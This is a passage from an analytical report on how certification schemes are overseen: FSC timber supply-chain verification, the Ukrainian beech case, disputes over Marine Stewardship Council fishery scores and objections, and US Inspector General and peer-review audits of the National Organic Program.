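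The same investigation caught a second Vietnamese company, Tam Phuc Gia Lai, which had skipped its annual audits by telling its certifier that it had no certified sales to declare. According to FSC's *Integrity of wood pellets supply chains at risk* (2023), it was selling products with FSC claims throughout that time.

### How transaction verification works

FSC calls this method transaction verification. FSC and ASI first choose a product and a region, often after allegations. The certified companies they select must then hand over records of what they bought and sold, usually for one calendar year.

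ASI matches each seller's figures against the buyer's. It also compares the total volume leaving the certified forests with the volume that manufacturers sell as certified. If the figures don't match, it investigates the companies involved and may go back to the forest to check whether anyone cut the trees. When ASI finds deliberate false claims, it recommends that FSC block the company.

If a buyer and seller agree to lie, their records can match and still be false, so investigators sometimes need to test the product as well. A laboratory can identify the type of fibre in paper or the kind of tree in a board, though a correct species does not prove that the wood came from a certified forest. Timberbiz's *Bamboo toilet paper not up to scratch* describes allegations that toilet rolls sold as bamboo, from brands identified by the British consumer group Which?, contained other wood. ASI then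 traced the records of 14 certified companies back to the source, and one supplier was suspended.

The largest recent round covered Vietnam. According to FSC's *Final results of the Vietnam Forest Management investigation* (2025), ASI collected records for 2022 from 56 holders of forest certificates and 368 companies further along the supply chain, and looked more closely at ten groups of linked companies. Certifiers terminated six certificates because the holders would not submit their data. A few other companies left the scheme voluntarily, in some cases perhaps to avoid scrutiny. ASI recommended blocking three certificate holders, and FSC was considering blocking another for obstructing the investigation. FSC published the results in August 2025, more than two and a half years after the last sales they covered.

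Many small Vietnamese growers share a group certificate, and ASI also found that some group managers let members sell directly to buyers. The managers did not know about these sales, and the buyers wrote the invoices, so agreement between the buyers' and sellers' records proves very little.

A separate investigation of birch plywood led FSC to block four companies, according to Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe*. Investigators had trouble confirming where the birch came from because some companies would not cooperate or lacked documents, and others had lost their certificates before the investigation ended (FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation*).

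Nobody can work out from these rounds how common false claims are. FSC and ASI choose supply chains that already look suspicious, which raises the measured rate, but they investigate only some of the mismatches, which lowers it. FSC has rejected a claim by Preferred by Nature that false claims are widespread, calling its evidence outdated and unverified. Earthsight, however, cites undercover journalists who visited nine Chinese plywood factories in 2018 and heard seven admit to putting FSC logos on uncertified wood. Nine factories is a small sample, and salespeople may exaggerate what they can do for a buyer. A random sample of transactions would give a much better estimate.

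### Tracking every sale

ASI now uses transaction verification regularly, and the companies it selects must take part. But most certified companies are not in a verification round at any given time, and FSC does not yet require all of them to report every sale.

Earthsight traces FSC's earlier attempts to 2013, when FSC launched an online platform for companies to report their certified purchases and sales. FSC meant to make the platform compulsory but made it voluntary after industry objected. Few companies signed up. In January 2019 FSC announced that it would retire the platform, and little more than a year later it dropped a simpler voluntary replacement. A voluntary system was unlikely to work because the companies with most to hide could stay out. Earthsight also notes that FSC gets most of its income from chain-of-custody certificates. That may be why FSC backed away from a compulsory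 system, but the cost and inconvenience to honest companies could explain the decision equally well.

Kingfisher, a British home-improvement retailer, proposed mandatory tracking in 2022 and again in 2025 (Holst, 2025, *Be brave, be part of the solution*). FSC's members passed the second proposal, Motion 30, in October 2025. Robinson (2025), chief executive of the certifier Soil Association Certification, describes the plan in *FSC General Assembly 2025*. Every chain-of-custody certificate holder would report each certified sale online, with the volume and species, and the customer would confirm it. An assessment of costs and data security comes first, then a roadmap with a target date of 2030. FSC opened its tracing tool, FSC Trace, to all certificate holders in January 2026 as a first step towards tracking volumes.

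Robinson notes that the motion does not explicitly start with the forests. This could be a serious gap, because if the first seller can report more certified wood than the forest produced, the records of every later sale can match and the label will still be false.

The Sustainable Biomass Program, a label for wood fuel, already runs a compulsory traceability system. Holst reports in *SBP proves supply-chain traceability doesn’t take a decade—or a blockchain* that the program built it in just over a year, and that material loses its certified status if nobody logs it. The program has almost 400 certificate holders. FSC had more than 41,000 chain-of-custody certificates by 2020, many for products with longer and more complex supply chains, so it would need more time to build such a system, but it has had since 2013 to do so.

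### Illegal beech from a certified forest

In a June 2020 report, after an 18-month investigation, Earthsight concluded that Ikea was selling chairs made from beech illegally felled in Ukraine. Much of the wood came from Velyky Bychkiv, a state forestry enterprise in the Carpathian mountains and a client of SGS. Earthsight found no evidence that anyone had mixed uncertified wood into these chairs. The beech came from a certified forest, so the sales records could have matched at every step, and even perfect tracking would not have caught the illegal felling.

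The dispute was about when the enterprise had cut the timber. Ukrainian law bans sanitary felling, the removal of diseased or damaged trees, from 1 April to 15 June, when animals breed. Government inspectors found that Velyky Bychkiv had illegally licensed such felling at more than a hundred sites during that period in 2018. Their findings were public, but SGS left them out of its next audit report.

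In a reply reprinted in Earthsight's *Flatpacked Forests FAQ* (2020), FSC said that its certifiers and ASI understood the ban to apply only in breeding areas designated by local authorities, and that Velyky Bychkiv had logged elsewhere. Earthsight answered that the inspectors disagreed. FSC had apparently disagreed too, since it had told Earthsight before publication that the ban covered all areas. IKEA carried out two investigations of its own and said that both pointed to the difficulty of interpreting the law.

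FSC wrote to the Ukrainian authorities about the ban, and a lawyer set out their replies in a report for FSC's Ukrainian office. The environment ministry and the inspectorate both said that the ban applied to all forests. The state forest agency pointed to a conflict between laws. The lawyer thought the ban was badly drafted and noted that the agencies' letters were not legally binding, so SGS's reading was at least arguable. But most forestry enterprises had stopped sanitary felling during the breeding season anyway, to avoid trouble with inspectors. SGS left the inspectors' findings out of the audit, so readers could not judge for themselves. It could have reported the findings and explained why it disagreed.

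After an earlier Earthsight report in 2018, ASI spent four days inspecting two neighbouring forestry enterprises in Ukraine. Forest Trends' *Timber Legality Risk Dashboard* (2022) records that ASI called the allegations "not unfounded" but decided that the certifiers had met their requirements. Earthsight objected that ASI had mostly inspected planted spruce, which is prone to disease and therefore more likely to need sanitary felling. In 2019 ASI found that SGS had known about a corruption investigation at another enterprise but left it out of its report, which ASI recorded as a minor fault.

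An Viet Phat's certifier may have had too little information, and a shared record of sales would help. At Velyky Bychkiv, the certifier could read the inspectors' findings but did not report them. A stricter accreditor might fix this problem, though more data would not. But ASI was badly placed to be strict, because it had accepted the same reading of the law as SGS.

FSC's new Ukrainian standard, in force since March 2020, requires forest managers to assess corruption risks and suggests that auditors check court registers and media reports. For most findings, auditors still decide whether a suspension is justified. In December 2020, European timber regulators issued guidance telling importers that FSC certification alone was not enough to show that Ukrainian wood carried a negligible risk of being illegal.

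## Fishery certification: the dispute over lenient assessments

Many disputes over the Marine Stewardship Council's label for wild-caught fish resemble the one over Ukrainian beech, in which SGS and its critics had much the same facts but disagreed about how to read the law. Certifiers and their critics reach different scores from the same surveys of a fish stock, and the critics suspect that certifiers favour the fisheries that pay them.

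The conservation group WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood companies, set up the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997. By March 2026, 789 fisheries were taking part in its program, accounting for 19.5% of the world's wild marine catch, according to MSC's *Annual report 2026 summary* (2026). That count includes fisheries that are suspended or do not yet have a certificate.

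### From hiring a certifier to using the label

The client first defines the fishery it wants certified, which can be as small as a few boats owned by one company. It then chooses a certifier from those accredited by ASI, the FSC-owned company that also oversees forest certifiers. The client pays for the assessment and for an audit every year afterwards. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) cites an MSC estimate that most assessments cost between $15,000 and $120,000. Annual audits of the large Alaskan salmon fishery once cost $75,000, so a certifier can earn more from a big client's audits than from the original assessment.

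The certifier's team visits the fishery, interviews people and drafts a report with scores. According to MSC's *How we meet best practice*, two independent scientists check the draft scores and outsiders can comment. A second qualified person at the certifier then decides whether to grant the certificate.

The scores cover three principles: the health of the stock, the effect on the ecosystem, and how well the fishery is managed. MSC's *Get Certified*, a guide for clients, lists 25 performance indicators under these principles (other MSC material gives 28). To be certified, a fishery must score at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and average at least 80 under each principle. A fishery that scores between 60 and 79 on an indicator can still be certified on the condition that it raises that score to 80 within five years.

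One judgement can decide whether a fishery passes. Suppose one principle has four equally weighted indicators, and a strict certifier scores them 55, 80, 85 and 90. The fishery fails because one score is below 60 and the average is 77.5, below the required 80. A more generous certifier gives 65 instead of 55 and the same scores for the rest. The average is then 80, and the fishery passes with one condition.

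The certifier also decides when the fishery has met the condition. It reviews the evidence at each annual audit, and once it thinks the indicator deserves 80, it raises the score and closes the condition. A lenient certifier could help its client first by setting a condition when it should have refused certification, and again by closing that condition too soon.

### How certifiers and MSC earn their money

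A certifier gets no share of fish sales, so it has little reason to care how popular the label is, except that a popular label attracts more fisheries.

MSC receives none of the audit fees. It earns royalties from companies that put its logo on their products, based on the volume of seafood. A wholly owned trading company handles the licensing (MSC, 2025). Christian and colleagues found that these royalties grew from 7% of MSC's budget in 2006 to 49%, or $10.2 million, in 2011. They have probably grown a great deal since, because MSC (2026) reports a record volume of labelled seafood.

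MSC therefore gains when large fisheries pass, whichever certifier they use. It writes the standard and explains its terms, though it does not decide on individual certificates. Stricter supervision by ASI could correct a certifier that scores too generously, but not a standard that is too lenient, because ASI has to apply MSC's rules as they are.

In 2009 the British supermarket Waitrose refused to sell certified New Zealand hoki because the boats dragged nets along the seabed. If more retailers did that, MSC would lose royalties and certifiers would lose clients. But one bad certificate damages the whole label, and the certifier that issued it still keeps the fee.

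### The charge in *Nature*

Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues (2010) argued in *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis*, an opinion article in Nature, that the system creates a potential conflict of interest, because certifiers that interpret the criteria leniently "might expect to receive more work" and would profit from the annual audits. They also thought that market incentives had pushed MSC towards ever larger industrial fisheries. Walmart had promised in 2006 to sell only MSC-certified wild fish in North America, and it needed far more than small boats could supply.

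Their evidence was a list of certificates they considered undeserved. The spawning stock of Bering Sea pollock, the largest certified fishery, had fallen by 64% between 2004 and 2009, and its certifier was recommending a second certificate. Pacific hake was certified in 2009 after its stock had fallen 89% from its 1980s peak. One certifier, Moody Marine, had recommended certifying Antarctic toothfish, although nobody had ever collected the species' eggs or larvae. It had also assessed the Antarctic krill fishery of the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine, which was certified in May 2010. According to Ohlemeier (2026), in *Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine’s Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC*, the fishery has recently been certified again.

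These examples give some reason to doubt the certificates but little evidence of the certifiers' motives. Fish stocks rise and fall for natural reasons, and MSC expected the pollock to recover. Jacquet and colleagues did not show that any certifier won clients by being lenient or that any fishery chose a certifier for its leniency. They declared that the Pew Charitable Trusts funded the research project where two of them worked, and that Pew's conservation arm had objected to the pollock and krill certificates. Scientists wrote to Nature both for and against MSC, according to Scientific American's *'Sustainable' Seafood Labels Come Under Fire*.

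### Nineteen objections

Three years later, Jacquet and two of the other critics joined a larger group to examine what happened when outsiders challenged a certificate. After a certifier announced its decision, anyone who had taken part in the assessment could file a formal objection within 15 working days. MSC then appointed an independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer. Objecting cost up to £15,000 until August 2010, when MSC lowered the maximum to £5,000.

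Christian and colleagues collected all 19 formal objections filed up to the end of 2012 and recorded the fishing gear, certified tonnage, objectors, main concerns and result for each. Only one of the fisheries was refused a certificate. The other seventeen were certified, including hoki, which had faced two objections. These seventeen made up 12% of the 141 certified fisheries with available data, but 35% of certified seafood by weight. Bering Sea pollock accounts for more than half of that tonnage, so the 35% reflects one huge fishery more than widespread opposition.

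The researchers judged leniency by comparing the objectors' arguments and published research with the wording of MSC's three principles. They did not rescore any fishery or compare the disputed certificates with a sample of undisputed ones. Their conclusion that the principles are "too lenient and discretionary" is therefore an expert interpretation of selected cases and depends on the evidence in those cases.

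Pacific hake is one of the stronger cases. A new stock assessment appeared in 2009, while the certifier was still working on its report. The objectors said it showed an unacceptably high risk of overfishing, but the certifier did not take it into account. The adjudicator ruled that MSC's procedures allowed this because the assessment had come out after the process began, even though the peer review was not yet finished. The adjudicator added that the new figures would not have changed the result, because the stock was projected to fall only as far as the limit.

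In the Canadian longline swordfish fishery, boats caught about 20,000 swordfish a year, along with roughly 100,000 sharks and 1,200 endangered loggerhead turtles. Observers covered only 5% of the fishing. The certifier passed the fishery with six conditions on its ecosystem effects. Canadian harpoon boats, which caught swordfish and no other animals, scored perfectly on the ecosystem principle and got the same label. For threatened species, MSC's standard required only that a fishery avoid "serious or irreversible harm", and a certifier could reasonably argue that one fishery among many did not cause such harm. The lenient result therefore seems to reflect mainly a weakness in the standard.

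Objectors to the certification of Gulf of Alaska pollock pointed out that courts had found the fishery in breach of national law. MSC later explained that its requirement of respect for laws was "different to compliance with laws". A certifier that had scored the fishery generously on this point could then cite MSC in its defence.

The one objection that succeeded is the clearest case against a certifier. The Faroe Islands had withdrawn from international talks on sharing the mackerel stock and set their own catch limits. DNV, which also certified DuChateau's flooring supplier, still decided that the Faroese fishery should pass. Marine Scotland, a Scottish government body, objected in July 2010, and the fishery did not get its certificate. Christian and colleagues call DNV's scoring flagrant inflation. They mention no action by ASI against DNV or any other certifier in the 19 cases.

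### How to count a successful objection

MSC disputed the paper's method and the researchers' motives. It pointed out that the researchers or their employers had filed about a third of the objections, according to AFP's *'Sustainable fish' label comes under fire* (2013). The paper's table supports this. Greenpeace, Oceana, the Ecology Action Centre and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition all had staff among the authors, and at least one of the four took part in six of the 19 objections. This is a good reason to be careful with the paper's account of individual fisheries, but it does not affect the count of refusals, which anyone can check.

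MSC also said that objections had added 13 conditions in nine cases where the fishery was certified, and that certifiers had refused nine other applicants without any objection being filed. WholeFoods Magazine reported MSC's complaint that the researchers had treated objections as something one side wins and the other loses. That criticism is fair, because an objector who gets a fishery to protect seabirds has achieved something even if the fishery is still certified. But a new condition also suggests that the certifier was too lenient at first, so the 13 conditions support part of the critics' case as well as MSC's.

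Later counts differ just as much:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Refusals after 19 objections, to the end of 2012 | 1 |
| AFP, reporting MSC's reply | Certified fisheries that got new conditions after an objection | 9 |
| MSC, in a later, undated count | Any change to the assessment, in 46 completed cases since 2001 | About 4 in 5 |
| MSC, same count | Refusals in those 46 cases | 2 |

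In SkeenaWild's *Alaska salmon fishery objection dismissal ‘seriously undermines’ MSC credibility*, campaigners against the Alaskan salmon certificate say that about 95% of objections are dismissed. That is compatible with MSC's figure of four in five if only a refusal counts as success, because 44 of MSC's 46 cases then failed, or about 96%. Counting only refusals is too strict, but MSC's figure is too lenient because it treats a minor change to a fishery's action plan the same as a new condition. A more useful count would show how often an objection lowered a score below 80 or below 60.

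### What adjudicators were allowed to decide

Adjudicators decided only whether the certifier had made a material error of procedure, scoring or condition setting, according to the objection form used in RSPB's *Alaska Salmon Fishery MSC Notice of Objection*. They did not reassess the fishery. Under the 2010 rules, an adjudicator could send a score back if the certifier had got an important fact wrong or ignored important information. Otherwise, the objector had to show that "no reasonable certification body" could have given that score on the evidence.

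This test protects certifiers that are consistently generous but never absurd. Suppose careful experts could give an indicator anything from 55 to 70. A certifier that always gave 70 would pass every such fishery, and an adjudicator would have to dismiss every objection to its scores. The test has a purpose, since a lawyer should not overrule fisheries scientists on a close question. But it means that a low rate of upheld objections shows only that certifiers rarely made mistakes an adjudicator could correct, not that their scores were about right.

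The low rate does not prove that certifiers were lenient either, because the objections may have been weak. Some never got a full hearing. One Danish group withdrew because of the cost, a local resident did not pay the fee, and the objector to the Mexican sardine certificate reached an agreement with the client. The nine refusals that nobody had asked for are mild evidence that certifiers could say no, although 183 fisheries had been certified by then. The refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because a fishery that expects to fail may never apply.

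The certifier also kept much of the power when an objection succeeded. When an industry association challenged Moody Marine's assessment of Russian pollock, the adjudicator found at least one score inadequately justified. According to SeafoodSource's *MSC sends pollock decision back to Moody Marine*, he gave the certifier time to respond. In such cases a certifier could lower its score, or keep it and write a better justification.

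### The missing test for shopping

Objections are a poor way to test the 2010 charge about competition between certifiers. A direct test would compare different certifiers' scores for similar fisheries, or track the scores of fisheries that changed certifier. There seems to be no published study of either kind, so nobody has shown whether auditor shopping is common or rare among fisheries.

MSC has much of the data that such a study would need. It publishes the assessment reports and a downloadable log of conditions. The 115 recertifications in the year to March 2026 should provide enough cases, if some of those fisheries had changed certifier. The researchers would need to allow for changes in the rules. MRAG, itself a certifier, studied early MSC fisheries in 2011 and found that 9% had fallen below 80 on a measure of stock status, which it attributed to revised scoring methods. If a fishery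 changed certifier at the same time as the rules changed, the new rules could make it look as if the fishery had shopped for a lenient certifier, or could hide that it had.

### Peer review and the assurance review

Independent scientists were already reviewing assessments in 2010. In September 2017, after an 18-month pilot, MSC handed the process to a Peer Review College (MSC's *PRC Structures and Procedures*, 2022). The college assigns the two reviewers, so certifiers can't pick sympathetic ones. Certifiers must answer the reviewers' comments, and the reviewers then look at the answers, but the certifier still sets the scores. Peer review makes careless scoring harder to get away with, but it probably does less to prevent generous scores that a reviewer would have set only a little lower.

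In 2018 MSC began a wider review of its assurance system, the set of checks on its certifiers, and asked ASI to examine how certifiers set and closed conditions. According to MSC's *Maintaining our assurance system*, ASI found that certifiers closed most conditions in line with the rules but saw room for improvement. ASI was already responsible for supervising these certifiers, so it was partly assessing its own work.

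Make Stewardship Count's *MSC March 2019 Conditions consultation survey* (2019), a coalition's draft response to MSC, reproduces ASI's recommendations. A client had to write an action plan for each condition but did not have to carry it out. The certifier could still close the condition if other evidence justified a score of 80. This is defensible, because a stock may recover for reasons nobody planned, but it makes it hard for outsiders to see whether the fishery did anything. ASI suggested making the plans binding, with exceptions for new information. It also recommended giving outsiders some right of reply when a certifier closed a condition. At the time they could only complain to the certifier or ASI, and the coalition noted that a fishery could keep fishing with a flawed score for a year until the next audit.

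MSC tightened the rules in March 2020, requiring certifiers to report more about each condition and pass on the complaints they received. MSC's summary of the changes doesn't mention binding plans or a right to comment on closures. Ecology Action Centre (2022), the Canadian group that had objected to the swordfish certificate, had wanted every condition met before a fishery could be certified again.

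The review also covered conflicts of interest. MSC compared its programme with others and decided against any substantial change, citing peer review among its reasons. Its example of a conflict was an assessor who also worked as a consultant for the same fishery. That risk is real but much narrower than the charge in Nature that certifiers depend on the fisheries that hire them.

### Sending objections to the accreditor

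In February 2025 MSC began a 12-month pilot of a revised objections process. An adjudicator now checks only whether the objector is entitled to object. ASI then decides which points are eligible and, in most cases, investigates whether the certifier followed the rules. ASI publishes its findings, and the certifier must respond and make any necessary corrections before granting the certificate. ASI can still refer a dispute to the adjudicator for a hearing, but MSC expects this only in exceptional circumstances.

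MSC wanted a faster and cheaper process. It expects ASI to resolve most objections in two to three months, compared with up to nine before, and objectors should need lawyers less. The change also addresses an old complaint from Jacquet and colleagues, who noted that only two of the four adjudicators in 2010 listed any experience of fisheries management. ASI can use technical experts and, unlike an adjudicator, can sanction a certifier that keeps making the same mistake.

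But objectors have lost an independent route. They now have to persuade ASI, which accredited the certifier and is paid by it, of an error that ASI's own supervision may have missed. ASI's record on this is mixed, though it may have been right in both of the following cases. In Victoria it faulted SCS after neighbours complained. When MSC asked it to re-examine audits by SCS and another certifier after allegations of shark finning, the investigations rejected the campaigners' claims, according to MSC's *Independent review of Slipping Through the Net report*.

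To test the idea beforehand, ASI analysed 50 past objections and agreed with the adjudicators' decisions more than 95% of the time. MSC took this as evidence that ASI could do the job to the same standard. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the adjudicators had sided with the certifier in nearly every dispute, ASI could have matched them nearly every time by always doing the same. MSC did not say in its announcement how many of the objections the adjudicators had upheld, or whether ASI's staff knew the results in advance. Even perfect agreement would show only that ASI was as strict as the adjudicators, whom critics considered too deferential.

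The new rules still keep objections narrow. MSC (2025) explains that objections should concern the certifier's performance, and that anyone who disagrees with the standard should say so when MSC next revises it. This division is sensible, but many of the strongest complaints of 2013 were about the standard itself.

The pilot year ended in February 2026, and MSC does not appear to have published the results of its review. The number of objections resolved and the average time taken to resolve them would show whether the process has become faster. To find out whether it has become more lenient, MSC could ask the previous adjudicators to rule on a sample of the objections ASI has decided, without telling them ASI's decisions.

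## US organic certification: audits of a government accreditor

The public has seen only a short summary of the independent evaluation of ASI, the private accreditor for forest and fishery certification. The accreditor for US organic certification is a government body, and government auditors have examined it several times and published their findings.

### The National Organic Program

In the late 1980s, American organic companies failed to agree on common standards and asked Congress for federal ones, and Congress passed a law in 1990. According to Rawson's *Organic Agriculture in the U.S.* (2005), a briefing for members of Congress, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then took about a decade to write the detailed rules. The National Organic Program (NOP), an office in USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service, has been fully operational since October 2002. It is illegal to call a product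 organic unless it meets the standards, and all but the smallest producers need a certificate.

A farm or food company hires a certifier, either a private body or a state agency, and the certifier checks it every year. USDA accredits the certifiers, charges them fees and reviews each one for renewal every five years. By 2009 there were 98 certifiers, 44 of them foreign, with about 28,000 clients, as Kepner (2010) reported for the campaign group Beyond Pesticides. In 2005 a federal subsidy covered up to three quarters of a client's certification costs, with a maximum of $500.

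NOP also writes the standards and takes action against companies that break them, so it does the work of both FSC and ASI, plus some law enforcement. Its sanctions have legal force. Under USDA's rules, a certifier whose accreditation is revoked cannot get it back for at least three years. A suspended certifier can ask for reinstatement at any time if it proves it has corrected its faults. The Secretary of Agriculture appoints the 15 members of the National Organic Standards Board, which advises on the rules and on which substances farmers and food companies may use.

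### The 2005 audit

USDA's Inspector General audits the department's programs and reports to Congress. NOP does not choose these auditors, and it cannot keep their conclusions private.

The Inspector General's first audit of NOP, in July 2005, dealt mostly with how the office was run. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2006), NOP had no procedure for working with the Standards Board. In April 2004 it had issued guidance on pesticides, livestock feed and animal health without consulting the Board. Organic companies and members of Congress thought the guidance changed the rules, and the Secretary withdrew it a month later. NOP had also not acted on 26 of the Board's recommendations about which materials to allow or prohibit.

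NOP had still not decided eight complaints from fiscal year 2003. One alleged that someone had added a prohibited substance to an organic product. The investigators could not proceed until an NOP expert interpreted the rules, but NOP had no procedure for providing one.

The Agricultural Marketing Service accepted all ten of the Inspector General's recommendations. According to Rawson, it promised either solutions by the end of September 2005 or draft procedures by the end of December.

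### The 2010 audit

Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the 1990 law, helped secure money for a second audit, according to his office's *Leahy Hails USDA's Acceptance of I.G.'s Findings in Organic Program Audit*. This time the auditors went into the field, visiting four certifiers and examining 20 of their clients. They published seven findings and 14 recommendations in March 2010.

The Inspector General wrote in the summary of *Oversight of the National Organic Program* (2010) that the Agricultural Marketing Service had carried out eight of the ten recommendations from 2005. The summary does not name the other two, but the auditors repeated their earlier criticism of enforcement and of slow responses to complaints.

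Between January 2006 and February 2008, investigators at the Agricultural Marketing Service sent the National Organic Program (NOP) their findings on five organic businesses and recommended enforcement. NOP took between 7 and 32 months to act against four of them, which kept selling their products as organic in the meantime. It never took the recommended action against the fifth, which had sold ordinary mint as organic for two years. One business signed an agreement to stay out of organic certification for five years but kept using the label, and the agency didn't notice.

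NOP had also left 19 of 41 complaints unresolved for an average of about three years. When the auditors pointed this out in January 2009, managers said they had not known the status of the cases. NOP had no proper system for tracking complaints, so nobody noticed how old they were. By June, it had resolved 13 of the 19, so most of them had probably not required years of investigation.

The auditors also found that NOP had never visited five of its 44 foreign certifiers, although its rules required on-site reviews. Those five had certified about 1,500 farms and businesses. About half of the foreign certifiers that NOP did visit had waited more than two years. Kepner reports that NOP had not expected so many foreign applications and had no policy for places where travel might be dangerous. It could have declined to accredit certifiers it was unable to visit. By the time the audit came out,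 NOP had visited four of the five.

The auditors visited four certifiers, which together had about 5,000 clients, and found that none of them periodically tested for pesticide residues. The 1990 law required such tests, but NOP had left the requirement out of its regulations, partly because of the cost and partly because it regarded organic certification as a check on how farmers grow food, not on what the food contains. The certifiers told the auditors they thought the regulations required testing only in certain circumstances (USDA Agricultural Marketing Service, 2012). This was a fair reading, so most of the blame belongs to NOP. Four certifiers are too few to show that no certifier tested, but the auditors found no assurance that any of the others did so regularly.

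NOP had also been lenient with California, which had more organic land than any other state and over 2,000 certified operations. In 2004 NOP let the state run its own organic enforcement without the required procedures for handling violations, because officials wanted to let the state develop them as it went along. Officials found in 2005 that the procedures were still missing, and the state had not finished them by November 2009.

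The Agricultural Marketing Service agreed with all 14 recommendations. It increased NOP's staff from 16 to 31 and expected to finish the work within the 2010 financial year. The service had planned to introduce residue testing by September 2010 but did not publish the rule until November 2012. Certifiers must now test samples from at least 5% of their clients each year. *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements*, a 2017 audit by the Inspector General, found weak controls on imports.

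### Reviews that NOP arranged itself

NOP's regulations require a separate review of NOP as an accreditor, in which a panel of peers examines its accreditation procedures, its reports on certifiers and its decisions. USDA's original rules required the panel to report to NOP's own program manager.

For years there was no panel. Rawson explains that the law was vague about practical matters, such as where to find enough experts on organic accreditation who were not accredited certifiers. In 2003 NOP instead hired the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. ANSI delivered its report in late 2004.

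The National Organic Standards Board's *NOSB Statement on ANSI Audit of NOP Accreditation* (2005) reviewed the results of ANSI's audit. ANSI had found that NOP had no quality manual describing how its accreditation system worked and had set no minimum qualifications for its auditors. Some auditors who served as technical experts had no training in verifying organic production. NOP also had no policy to keep accreditation separate from its other activities, and the Board wanted a "clear wall" between accreditation and the handling of complaints, appeals and penalties.

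The Board thought ANSI's work was thorough but pointed out a large omission. ANSI had compared NOP's system with an international guide for accreditors, but it had not assessed whether NOP followed the accreditation procedures in its own regulations or whether its decisions were sound, although the regulations required both assessments.

NOP told the Board that it would have an independent review at least every three years. But the Inspector General found in 2010 that NOP had never set up the annual panel its regulations required, which NOP blamed on its budget. NOP later arranged reviews more regularly. ANSI carried out one of them remotely, according to the *2016 Peer Review Executive Summary*. In May 2018, ANSI sent a panel to NOP's offices.

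That panel criticized NOP's resources far more than its overall verdict suggests. The *2018 Peer Review Executive Summary* (Llerenas, Cadorette and Richardson, 2018) concluded that NOP generally complied with the international standard and its own procedures, but found that it had only seven auditors, one of them full-time, to cover 81 certifiers, 12 applicants and 54 satellite offices. At least two large certifiers had more than 20 satellite offices, and NOP's policy promised only that a visit would "ultimately take place". Eleven people handled complaints and enforcement, and NOP had received 349 complaints in a year. It had not documented its potential conflicts of interest with related bodies and had no impartiality committee.

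NOP's paid reviewers have worked quite differently from the Inspector General:

| | Inspector General, 2010 | ANSI panel, 2018 | ANSI National Accreditation Board, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | The Inspector General | ANSI, for NOP | ANSI's accreditation board, under contract to NOP |
| What they examined | NOP, four certifiers and 20 clients | NOP's offices and five certifiers' files | Five certifiers' files and interviews, all remotely |
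| Result | 7 findings, 14 recommendations | 10 areas for improvement, 2 recommendations | No findings, 6 comments |

Reviewers have reported fewer problems since 2018. In 2021 they asked for improvement in one area, the analysis of risks to impartiality, according to *USDA Shares 2021 Peer Review Report and NOP Response*. The 2018 panel had raised a similar problem. The 2023 and 2025 reviews produced no findings.

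NOP has probably improved. The ANSI National Accreditation Board's *2025 ANAB Peer Review Report* (2025) praises it for carrying fewer unfinished evaluations into the next year and for concentrating on certifiers that need more attention. But the reviewers saw less than the Inspector General had. They did not visit a farm or watch an NOP auditor assess a certifier, so they could not have found problems that NOP had missed in the field.

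The reviewers were also gentle in how they classified problems. One person reviewed every appeal against a certifier's or NOP's decision, which the reviewers called a "significant risk" but recorded only as a comment. They also recorded the missed 2024 peer review as a comment and attributed it to a government shutdown. In *National Organic Program Response to 2025 Peer Review*, Tucker (2025), the head of NOP, attributed the 18-month gap to other factors, including the availability of key staff and the budget. She also wrote that NOP had begun training a team to handle appeals.

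Two of the three reviewers, Llerenas and Richardson, had served on the 2018 panel, and Richardson had sat on the Standards Board until 2017. They knew the program well, which helps in a short review but can also make reviewers less likely to question how an office does things. NOP could reduce this risk by letting the Standards Board or the Inspector General pick the panel. NOP does publish the reports and its replies.

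### Disclosing earlier refusals

US organic rules directly guard against auditor shopping. Section 205.401 requires applicants to name any certifier they have applied to before and to give the year and outcome. They must include a copy of any notice of non-compliance or refusal, if available, and describe how they have corrected the faults. Under section 205.405, an applicant refused by one certifier can apply to another at any time, but must give it the first certifier's notice.

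This rule removes the secrecy that helped Larkfield, the hypothetical software company, try several certifiers and discard the refusals. The next certifier learns that the last one refused and why. A client that was refused unfairly can still get a second opinion.

The rule depends on applicants telling the truth. If a company hides a refusal, the next certifier has no reason to ask about it, and a company that reapplies under a new name may be hard to recognise. The Chinese plywood company, for example, got a new FSC certificate under a different name. Certifiers could catch more of these companies if, before accepting an application, they had to search a shared register of refusals that listed owners' names and the locations of farms and factories.

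A farmer can also shop for a lenient certifier without ever being refused. In 2010 the Inspector General found that the four certifiers in the sample were enforcing different requirements, including on how much outdoor space livestock needed and how long they should spend there. A farmer who learned from neighbours which certifier was the most lenient could go there first and would have no refusal to disclose. Certifiers still differed in 2018, when the ANSI panel found that their inspection checklists varied considerably. Some might not prompt an inspector to check whether a company had bought enough organic produce to account for what it sold. Because this kind of shopping leaves no refusal notice, NOP can only deal with it by making certifiers apply the same standard.

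### Too few staff, unclear powers or capture

Most of the failures in the 2010 audit look like lax oversight. NOP had 16 people to supervise certifiers around the world, write standards and punish violations. It fell behind on nearly everything, including its own peer review panel, which no farm or food company had an obvious interest in blocking. In its first years it also had to introduce new rules, and officials told the auditors in 2005 that this had taken priority over working with the Standards Board.

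More staff helped, but the 2018 panel still thought NOP had too few auditors and too few people to handle complaints. The workload had also grown. NOP received 349 complaints in the year to May 2018, whereas the 2010 audit covered only 41 since 2004, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of complaint.

Staff shortages are a weaker explanation for the five enforcement cases, because investigators had already finished their work and NOP mainly had to decide on a penalty. Unclear powers probably played a part. The Inspector General recommended that the marketing service clarify NOP's authority to impose civil penalties and adopt a formal process for deciding when to use them. A manager who is unsure whether a fine is lawful may well take no action. But unclear powers hardly explain why NOP failed to monitor businesses after it had taken action.

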